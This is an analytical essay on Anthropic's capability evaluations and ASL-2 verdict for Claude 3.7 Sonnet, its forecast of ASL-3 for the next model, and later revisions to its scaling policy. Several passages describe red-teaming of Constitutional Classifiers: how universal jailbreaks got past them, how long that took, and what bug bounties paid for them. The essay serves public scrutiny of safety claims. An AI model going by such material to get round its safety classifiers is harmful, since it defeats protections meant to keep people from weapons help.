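| Planning trials | Uplift of 2.8x or less is acceptable; an assisted average of 80% indicates ASL-3 | Uplift of about 2.1x; assisted averages of 50% and 57%; a critical failure in every plan | Ruled out, by a modest margin |
| Expert red-teaming | No score; experts judge whether release without ASL-3 would meaningfully increase risk | Sometimes better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), but still made critical errors | Ruled out, by judgment |
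| Long-form virology tasks | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out; above 80% rules it in | 69.7% | Left open |
| Multimodal virology questions | Expert-level performance in every subdomain | Above the human baseline; no results by subdomain | Unclear |
| Weapons-knowledge questions | Match or exceed experts on at least 27 of 33 | Better than experts on 17 | Ruled out |
| LAB-Bench | At or above human level on all four tasks | Above humans on cloning, below them on figures | Lost its use |

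The last column is partly an interpretation. Anthropic drew conclusions about the planning trials, the red-teaming, the virology tasks and LAB-Bench, but not about the other two tests. The weapons-knowledge score is far enough below its threshold that its classification is clear. The multimodal virology result could be classified either way.

Three tests supported keeping the model at ASL-2, and none clearly supported moving it to ASL-3. Human experts judged the plans or answers in those three tests, while two of the other three tests are multiple-choice. Experts may notice faults in a long answer that a multiple-choice test cannot record, which would make the results supporting ASL-2 more trustworthy. But experts may also mark a model more harshly than an answer key does, and Anthropic published nothing that would distinguish between the two explanations.

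### From the results to the verdict

Anthropic summarised its reasoning in a few paragraphs and did not set it out step by step. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website analysing AI companies' safety claims, made this a general complaint in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). Companies publish scores, he argued, but usually do not explain why the scores show that a model is safe. His complaint about Anthropic's next system card was that the company did not identify which tests its conclusion depended on. The same is largely true of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, but the argument can be reconstructed as four premises:

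1. Tests of a whole attack plan count for more than tests of what the model knows.
2. Every plan in the planning trials contained a critical failure, even with the model's help.
3. The model raised scores by about 2.1x, which is under the 2.8x limit.
4. A model with these results is sufficiently far below the threshold, even allowing for improvements after testing.

Anthropic stated the first three in some form. The fourth is an assumption that it needs to get from the results to the verdict.

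#### Whole plans and separate facts

The planning trials are closer to the wording of the CBRN threshold than a quiz is, and outside researchers rank the evidence similarly. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks uplift studies on biological tasks highest, but argues that other evaluations are still useful. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, recommends experiments with clear controls and realistic conditions over assessments that lack rigour.

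Neither source automatically ranks Anthropic's trials highest. The SecureBio post responds to critics who want studies that measure success in real laboratories. Anthropic's trials had a control group, but participants only wrote plans, so the trials were still some distance from real conditions.

A bigger difficulty is that the long-form virology tasks also test a whole process. Ranking whole-process tests above knowledge tests therefore justifies discounting LAB-Bench and the virology questions, but not the long-form tasks, which produced the only result Anthropic itself called inconclusive. Discounting that result requires the narrower premise that tests of people using the model count for more than tests of the model working alone. This is reasonable for a threshold about helping people, but it would also let Anthropic discount a score in the rule-in zone, which it presumably did not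 intend.

#### Critical failures and the uplift limit

In the card, Anthropic put the critical failures first and gave them as the reason why the model's total uplift was still limited.

Anthropic's later decision on Claude Opus 4 suggests that this premise was not enough. Claude Opus 4 had the same record on critical failures and on the weapons-knowledge questions, and Anthropic still could not clear it. The clearest published difference between the two models is the uplift, which was 2.53x for Claude Opus 4 and about 2.1x for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The verdict therefore depends most on the third premise. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift had been 2.6x, Anthropic would probably have had to treat it as it later treated Claude Opus 4, regardless of the critical failures.

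This premise is uncomfortable to rely on because the limit is unexplained and the groups were probably small. Stein-Perlman called the thresholds for the uplift trial and the weapons questions in the next card "absurd". The criticism is fair for the 5x limit, which was probably unreachable, and partly fair for the high bar on the weapons questions, but less fair for the 2.8x limit that Anthropic relied on.

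The 2.1x may also be slightly low, because some participants may have used a version that still had safeguards. A chart caption in Anthropic's March 2025 post lists two preview versions for Sepal's participants and describes only one of them as designed to be helpful-only. The Anthropic employees used another preview or the production version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If some participants had a version that occasionally refused, they would have got less help than someone who stole the model and ran it without safeguards could get. The effect may be small, because a plan can be broken into innocent-looking questions, but it would lower the only result that was close to its threshold.

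### Testing the verdict against the burden of proof

A test that settles nothing can't supply the strong evidence that the policy requires, so Anthropic's case consists of the three favourable tests.

Together these results make a decent case that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below the threshold. The planning trials and the red-teaming provide most of the support, because they concern the kind of help that the threshold describes.

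The virology results are still some evidence that the model is near the threshold, because a model near it is more likely to score in the middle zone than one far below it. If, for illustration, 60% of models near the threshold and 30% of models far below it land in the middle zone, then someone who had put the chance of being near at 20% should raise it to 33%. The model is still more likely to be far below the threshold, but that is now less certain, and the policy calls for certainty on this point.

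Epoch AI's June 2025 analysis mainly concerned Claude Opus 4, but much of its reasoning also fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but it thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying ASL-3 to Opus 4 because the tests revealed too little to rule the danger out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed the expert baseline on the virology questions, LAB-Bench was already saturated, and the remaining tests were just as opaque to outsiders. Anyone who accepts Epoch AI's reasoning therefore needs another reason to treat the two models differently, and the uplift figure is again the best one available.

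Stein-Perlman did not expect evaluation results to affect companies' safeguards, training or release decisions much in practice. Claude Opus 4 is one case against his view, since Anthropic accepted stricter safeguards for it without proof that it was dangerous. This makes it less likely that Anthropic would have released any model under ASL-2 regardless of the results, though it does not show that its earlier decision on Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right.

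### How far is "sufficiently far"?

Anthropic concluded both that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was sufficiently far from the ASL-3 thresholds and that there was a "substantial probability" its next model might need ASL-3 safeguards. It had also left a test unresolved. Readers could fairly question how far the model was from thresholds that its successor might well cross.

Anthropic has a good answer to the part about the virology tasks, because the policy weighs all the evidence together. If any score above 50% had been enough to trigger ASL-3, a middle zone would have been unnecessary.

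The policy requires Anthropic to assess each notably more capable model separately, so the verdict on Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not have to cover its successor, which partly answers the point about the next model. "Sufficiently far" means far enough for this model to stay under ASL-2, a much shorter distance than the everyday phrase suggests.

However, the verdict has to cover improvements that customers or thieves might make to Claude 3.7 Sonnet itself. Anthropic's policy requires a new assessment after either a 4x gain in Effective Compute or six months of progress in fine-tuning and elicitation, so it in effect treats both as large enough to change the verdict. If a successor with perhaps 4x the Effective Compute had a substantial chance of needing ASL-3, six months of improvements might have brought Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a similar level. A new assessment would detect this in Anthropic's copy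 but not in a stolen one.

This inference is loose, because a successor can be much more than 4x ahead and a thief may be worse at improving models than Anthropic is. Fine-tuning the model on biology tasks and rerunning the tests would have been a better guide than either rule of thumb, but Anthropic did not describe doing this.

Anthropic strengthened its ASL-2 safeguards but did not treat Claude 3.7 Sonnet as "just barely below" the ASL-3 threshold, a classification that would have let the Responsible Scaling Officer limit further training. Early commentary on the release held that the model looked safe for now but that its uplift was not much below the threshold. In March 2025 Anthropic wrote that its models were "getting closer" to the threshold, which describes the February results better than "sufficiently far away" does.

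### The thresholds Anthropic withheld

Anthropic withheld some of the CBRN thresholds and results because it considers them sensitive, but it did not explain why. The obvious worry is that a list of the steps where a model is strong or weak would show an attacker what to ask it and when to look elsewhere for help.

Anthropic stated the threshold for each of the five biology tests that had one, so the withheld material probably concerns finer details or estimates built on the tests. Anthropic wrote that it estimates success rates across whole workflows for people with and without access to models, but it published no figures. Those figures would matter more than any score in the card, because they would make almost exactly the comparison in the policy.

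The figures could change how a reader sees the verdict, because the risk implied by a 2.1x uplift depends on the starting probability. The case for secrecy is strong for individual steps but much weaker for an overall rate, because an attacker could learn little from it about what to do. Anthropic might still have withheld the rate because the estimate was very uncertain and a bare number would have looked more exact than it was.

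According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, publishing test results gives the public evidence for a safety claim and lets other researchers check the method. Anthropic loses some of both benefits by withholding the link between scores and risk. Epoch AI concluded that outsiders can do little more than take the companies' word for most such tests, and that companies have an incentive to test or report too little because a worrying result brings extra safety work. Epoch AI would put more trust in outside evaluators. The partners who received the complete assessment of Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have filled this role, but they have not published their opinions of the verdict.

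Anthropic still disclosed more than its competitors. Epoch AI counted ten biological risk evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and found Anthropic's descriptions more detailed.

### AI research and cyber abilities

Anthropic also had to rule out the threshold for automating or dramatically speeding up AI research. It tests for an earlier checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an engineer two to eight hours, and counts a model that fails there as below the threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 23% on 42 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, against a bar of 50%. In a second test, the model had to remove near-duplicate entries from a file, and the bar was success in 20% of trials. It succeeded in 4 of 30, or 13%, which Anthropic called below the threshold "but close to it". A model with a true success rate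 of 20% would do that badly or worse about one time in four, so the second test alone is weak evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is below the bar. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's typical attempt scored only slightly better than returning the file unchanged.

In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Stein-Perlman questioned whether Anthropic had brought out the model's full ability, citing scores on part of RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from METR. Anthropic measured 24% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 21% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), but METR had earlier measured 51% for the older model. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because of differences in infrastructure, and Stein-Perlman acknowledged that he had not investigated how METR calculated its figure.

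He also objected that Anthropic scored the software problems on single attempts. Anthropic had earlier planned to count a problem as solved if the model succeeded once in ten tries, because developers can probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time. If better elicitation raised the SWE-bench score by the same factor as the RE-Bench gap, about 2.4, the 23% would become roughly 56% and exceed the bar. There is no evidence that the same factor applies to a different test, but a margin of more than two to one is less safe than it looks. The same doubt applies to the biology tests, for which outsiders mostly have no independent scores.

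Version 2.0 had no formal threshold for cybersecurity, so no result in that area could have triggered ASL-3 automatically. Anthropic listed the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks as something to investigate, and left the threshold and the safeguards for a later version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 13 of 23 easy challenges and 4 of 13 medium ones, up from 11 and 2 for its predecessor. Anthropic did not run the hardest challenges because the model had not succeeded widely on the medium ones. With a toolkit that handled the low-level steps, the model also stole all the target data in two of three simulated networks. Anthropic did not consider this a sign of immediate harm, since the toolkit did not yet work outside those simulations. Anthropic was also unsure whether helping with cyberattacks would amount to a catastrophic risk.

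## The forecast about the next model, and what followed

The Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card gave the model an ASL-2 verdict and forecast a "substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards". Three months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. The forecast was accurate in the policy's terms, but Anthropic had decided to use the safeguards before it knew whether the model needed them, and it has never publicly settled that question.

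### What Anthropic forecast

Anthropic hedged the forecast twice. "Substantial probability" could mean 20% or 60%, whereas "will likely need" would have meant more than 50%, and "may require" weakens the claim further. Some readers took the forecast more strongly. *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7*, for example, has a section headed "ASL-3 is Coming Soon".

Anthropic's later versions of the forecast also differ from the original. In the post announcing the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic said it had acknowledged a "very real possibility" that near-future models might warrant them, which is about as strong as the original but not limited to the next model. In the full report, it wrote that progress had suggested future models "would soon be near or cross the threshold", which is close to an unqualified prediction. Anthropic wrote both after testing Claude Opus 4, so only the February wording is a fair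 basis for judging the forecast.

The forecast is also about whether the next model will need ASL-3 safeguards, not whether it will have dangerous abilities. A model would need them even if Anthropic couldn't rule out that it had crossed the threshold. Suppose, as a made-up example, that Anthropic saw a 15% chance that the next model would clearly cross the threshold and a 35% chance that its results would be too close to call. The chance of needing ASL-3 would then be 50%, even though the model probably wouldn't clearly cross the threshold.

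Anthropic based the forecast on its recent CBRN testing, which had shown better results in all domains and some uplift. It gave no figures for how much better it expected the next model to be.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its predecessor did about equally well in the trials and on the weapons-knowledge questions. Anyone extrapolating from those results alone would have forecast no change. The signs of progress came from the expert red-teaming and from the growing number of automated tests on which the model matched people. Anthropic may also have relied on information about its next planned model that outsiders could not see.

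In a Frontier Red Team post of March 2025, Anthropic described a longer trend over a year and four model releases. It reported "early warning" signs of rapid progress, with models approaching or exceeding undergraduate skill in cybersecurity and expert knowledge in some areas of biology. It still judged that they did not substantially raise national security risks. Four releases are a better basis for a forecast than two, but the biology trend is about knowledge, and danger is hardest to infer from high knowledge scores.

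### Strengthening ASL-2 and preparing for ASL-3

In response to its results, Anthropic strengthened the safeguards around Claude 3.7 Sonnet by speeding up work on "targeted classifiers and monitoring systems", but did not say what they targeted. These additions did not change the model's ASL-2 level. Anthropic also continued to prepare the ASL-3 safeguards, and gave its Constitutional Classifiers as the example of progress.

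Constitutional Classifiers are language models that screen what users ask and what the main model answers, and block a narrow range of harmful content. Anthropic builds them in three steps:

1. It writes a "constitution" that sorts uses into prohibited ones, permissible ones that are close to the threat, and clearly permissible ones.
2. It generates artificial examples of questions and answers of each kind.
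3. It fine-tunes language models on the examples until they block the harmful ones and let the rest through.

The classifiers in use at the launch of Claude Opus 4 covered only biological weapons.

The classifiers' main purpose is to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a subject. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon, so a jailbreak that works on only one question would be of little use. A universal jailbreak would give that person the same help as a model without safeguards. A classifier makes this harder because the main model must understand the request well enough to answer it, while the classifier must recognise neither the request nor the answer. Disguising the content from the classifier may also make the answer worse.

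Anthropic had outside evidence that this worked. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a test in which the company invited 405 independent jailbreakers to get answers to ten forbidden questions from an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by a prototype of the system. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, none of them found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer most of the questions in roughly as much detail as an unguarded model would.

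A later public challenge gave less reassuring results. It used eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people got past the classifiers on the first. Four of them got through all eight, after at least 33 hours' work each and about 50 on average. They had to keep improving their method, and the last question alone took at least three more hours. Anthropic also scored how much useful detail the jailbroken answers contained. Across the eight questions, the answers earned about 69% of the points that a model without safeguards earned. Anthropic acknowledged that part of the shortfall arose because people moved on to the next question as soon as they had a passing answer.

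Fifty hours is a long time for a novice to spend on a jailbreak, but a determined expert could do it and publish the method for any number of novices to use. Anthropic therefore also needed to find jailbreaks early and fix them quickly. Its bug bounty programme paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for universal jailbreaks, or up to $520 an hour for 50 hours of work.

Anthropic tested its ASL-3 classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet through a programme with the bug bounty company HackerOne, which invited selected researchers to try to bypass them. The programme ran until 18 May 2025, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). The public version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed at ASL-2 throughout.

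This and other red-teaming found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic reported having fixes for them. In one experiment, it trained a classifier on artificial variations of known attacks, and the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. But on one set of biology questions, the classifier blocked 21.5% of harmless questions, up from 17.9%, so faster fixes can make the model less useful to ordinary biologists.

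It is uncertain how far the earlier challenges apply to the finished system. Anthropic deployed smaller classifiers than the ones people had attacked and tuned them to raise fewer false alarms. But the finished system blocked 98.3% of a collection of earlier attacks, compared with 93.1% for the older system. It also blocked every exchange from an internal trial in which people planned a biological attack.

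Anthropic did not claim to have closed the gap entirely. It expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on 10–20% of days, or fewer. Such limited availability is a real obstacle to someone who needs steady advice over months, but a smaller one to someone who can get a good plan in a single day and carry it out alone. Anthropic mentioned this second possibility but could not confidently assess it.

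Anthropic prepared separately for ASL-3 security by putting in place more than 100 controls to protect the model's weights. For example, two people must authorise access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data make it slow to copy files that large.

Anthropic also changed the standard eight days before the launch. Version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, amended a footnote so that ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the revision minor, and defending against a skilled employee is very difficult, but the standard it met in May was narrower than the one it was preparing for in February.

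### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. The table compares them with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the planning trial and the long-form virology tasks, using the figures in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the new models.

| Measure | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
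| Uplift in the planning trial (2.8x or less is acceptable) | 1.53x on the updated rubric | 1.70x | 2.53x |
| Virology task 1 (below 0.5 rules ASL-3 out, above 0.8 rules it in) | Slightly below Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Virology task 2 (same cut-offs) | Slightly below Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.635 | 0.720 |
| Safeguards | ASL-2 | ASL-2 | ASL-3 |

In the planning trial, people without a model averaged 25%, people with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42% and people with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic judged the result for Claude Opus 4 too close to the limit to rule ASL-3 out. If the Claude Opus 4 group had averaged 70%, the uplift would have reached 2.8x.

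Estimates of chance error support that judgment. If each group had ten people and the published spreads (13, 11 and 13 points) are standard deviations, the 95% range is roughly 1.8x to 3.6x for Claude Opus 4 and 1.2x to 2.4x for Claude Sonnet 4. Only the Opus 4 range includes the limit. These ranges, like those for the February trial, are not Anthropic's.

The case for Claude Sonnet 4 has two weaknesses, however. Anthropic ran its trial on an earlier version that was "likely less capable" than the one it released, and it called the results initial. It planned more testing but did not expect the additional results to change the decision.

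Both of Claude Sonnet 4's virology scores also fell in the middle zone. Anthropic correctly described them as below the rule-in threshold, but that does not rule ASL-3 out. As with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had to rely on other evidence.

Most of Claude Opus 4's improvement on the virology tasks came from designing genetic sequences and not from writing laboratory protocols.

Anthropic says that after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it decided to put its next, most advanced model under the stronger protections "preemptively", even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted them ready before they were needed and expected to improve them through use. This changes how the forecast should be read, because the plan did not depend on the test results. Anthropic later found Claude Opus 4 clearly better on some of the tests, and some outside red-teamers reported that it performed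 qualitatively differently from any model they had tried.

Anthropic added that it was still assessing the model and might return it to ASL-2 if it was below the threshold. It ruled out the need for ASL-4, the next level up, as its policy requires for any model under ASL-3.

### How good the forecast was

If the forecast is about what the policy requires, it came true, because Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's announcement described adopting them as erring on the side of caution, which the policy allows. That description makes the safeguards sound more optional than they were once Anthropic could not rule out the need for them.

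If the forecast is about dangerous ability, nobody outside Anthropic can say whether it came true, and apparently Anthropic can't either. More than a year after the launch, in its summary for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes the threshold. It had neither moved Claude Opus 4's successors back to ASL-2 nor shown that they needed ASL-3, and it treated them "conservatively" as though they had the ability. The 2026 laboratory trial did not settle the question either.

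The meaning of "our next model" also matters, because Claude Sonnet 4, the direct successor to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, stayed at ASL-2. Anthropic later wrote of its "next, most advanced model", which points to Claude Opus 4. That is the natural reading, since the most capable model sets the level of risk, but the February sentence would have fit a release of Claude Sonnet 4 alone equally well.

I would give the forecast less credit than the launch suggests, because Anthropic controlled the outcome. It had decided in advance to switch the safeguards on, so it would have launched under ASL-3 even if the test results had been somewhat lower. The evidence for the forecast is therefore Anthropic's own judgment that it could not rule out ASL-3.

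The consequences of the judgment had also changed. In February, if Anthropic had failed to clear Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it would have had to find interim measures or withhold the model. By May the safeguards were ready, so failing to clear Claude Opus 4 was much less disruptive. Ambiguous evidence is easier to call inconclusive when doing so causes less disruption. The uplift figures give an independent reason for treating the two models differently, so I don't think the safeguards' readiness explains the whole change, but it could have affected a close call.

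The forecast was more useful for planning than as a prediction, because it gave Anthropic a public reason to finish the classifiers and run the bug bounty in the 87 days between the two launches. Without that work, the inconclusive results in May would have forced Anthropic to either delay the new model or release it without the safeguards its policy called for.

OpenAI made a similar forecast in the same week. In the system card for deep research, its tool for long research tasks, it reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats and that it expected them to cross that line soon. In July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. As with Claude Opus 4, this was a precaution, taken without definitive evidence that the model could give a novice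 that much help. The two companies took these similar steps within two months of each other, which fits Anthropic's remark in February that most frontier models might soon be as difficult to assess. This is weaker confirmation than two independent tests would be, because both companies relied on similar benchmarks and on judgments about their own products.

### The policy after the forecast

Anthropic has since revised the policy under which it made the forecast. Version 2.1, from March 2025, added a higher CBRN threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026, a year after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

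Under version 2.0, Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. In version 3.0, it argued that such a promise could backfire, because if a careful developer stopped to build safeguards while others went ahead, the least careful would determine how fast the industry moved. Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer commits to following the recommendations if other developers don't. The reasoning is coherent, but a company can always find a less careful competitor, so the change makes the policy easier to keep.

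The biology thresholds changed too. Anthropic now calls them CB-1 and CB-2:

- CB-1 covers known weapons. It is close to the threshold that Anthropic applied to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and is limited to weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages".
- CB-2 covers new weapons. In version 3.0, the model can significantly help threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

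Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold in May 2026 to match the threat it was worried about more closely.

Anthropic also stopped attaching a fixed safety level to each threshold. It now recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. For its own CB-1 models, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as robust as ASL-3. Whether a model has really crossed CB-1 therefore matters much less than in 2025, because Anthropic already applies the safeguards and doesn't plan to weaken them.

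Outsiders can now see some of Anthropic's reasoning in its regular Risk Reports, which are meant to explain how it weighs a model's abilities, the threats and the safeguards together. Readers of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card had to reconstruct how the company got from scores to a verdict. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of these reports and must approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic loosened another check by requiring itself to share the unredacted reports with at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff.

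By early October 2026, Anthropic was treating all its newest models as CB-1 and none as CB-2. These were Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, all from September, and Haiku 5.5, from October. Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5's ability to help with known weapons using only automated tests, without experts or human participants. In 2025, such tests could not show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't need stronger safeguards. They are enough for Haiku 5.5 because Anthropic is no longer trying to show this and can apply the safeguards.

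Anthropic now uses the kinds of arguments it made about Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 for a higher threshold, CB-2. It placed Claude Opus 5.5 below that threshold mainly because expert red-teamers found that the model had few original ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature and made mistakes that users without the relevant expertise did not notice. Like the argument from critical failures, this assumes that the user won't correct the model's mistakes. That assumption is harder to make for CB-2, at least as Anthropic worded it in version 3.0, because an expert-backed team is much more likely than a novice to catch them.
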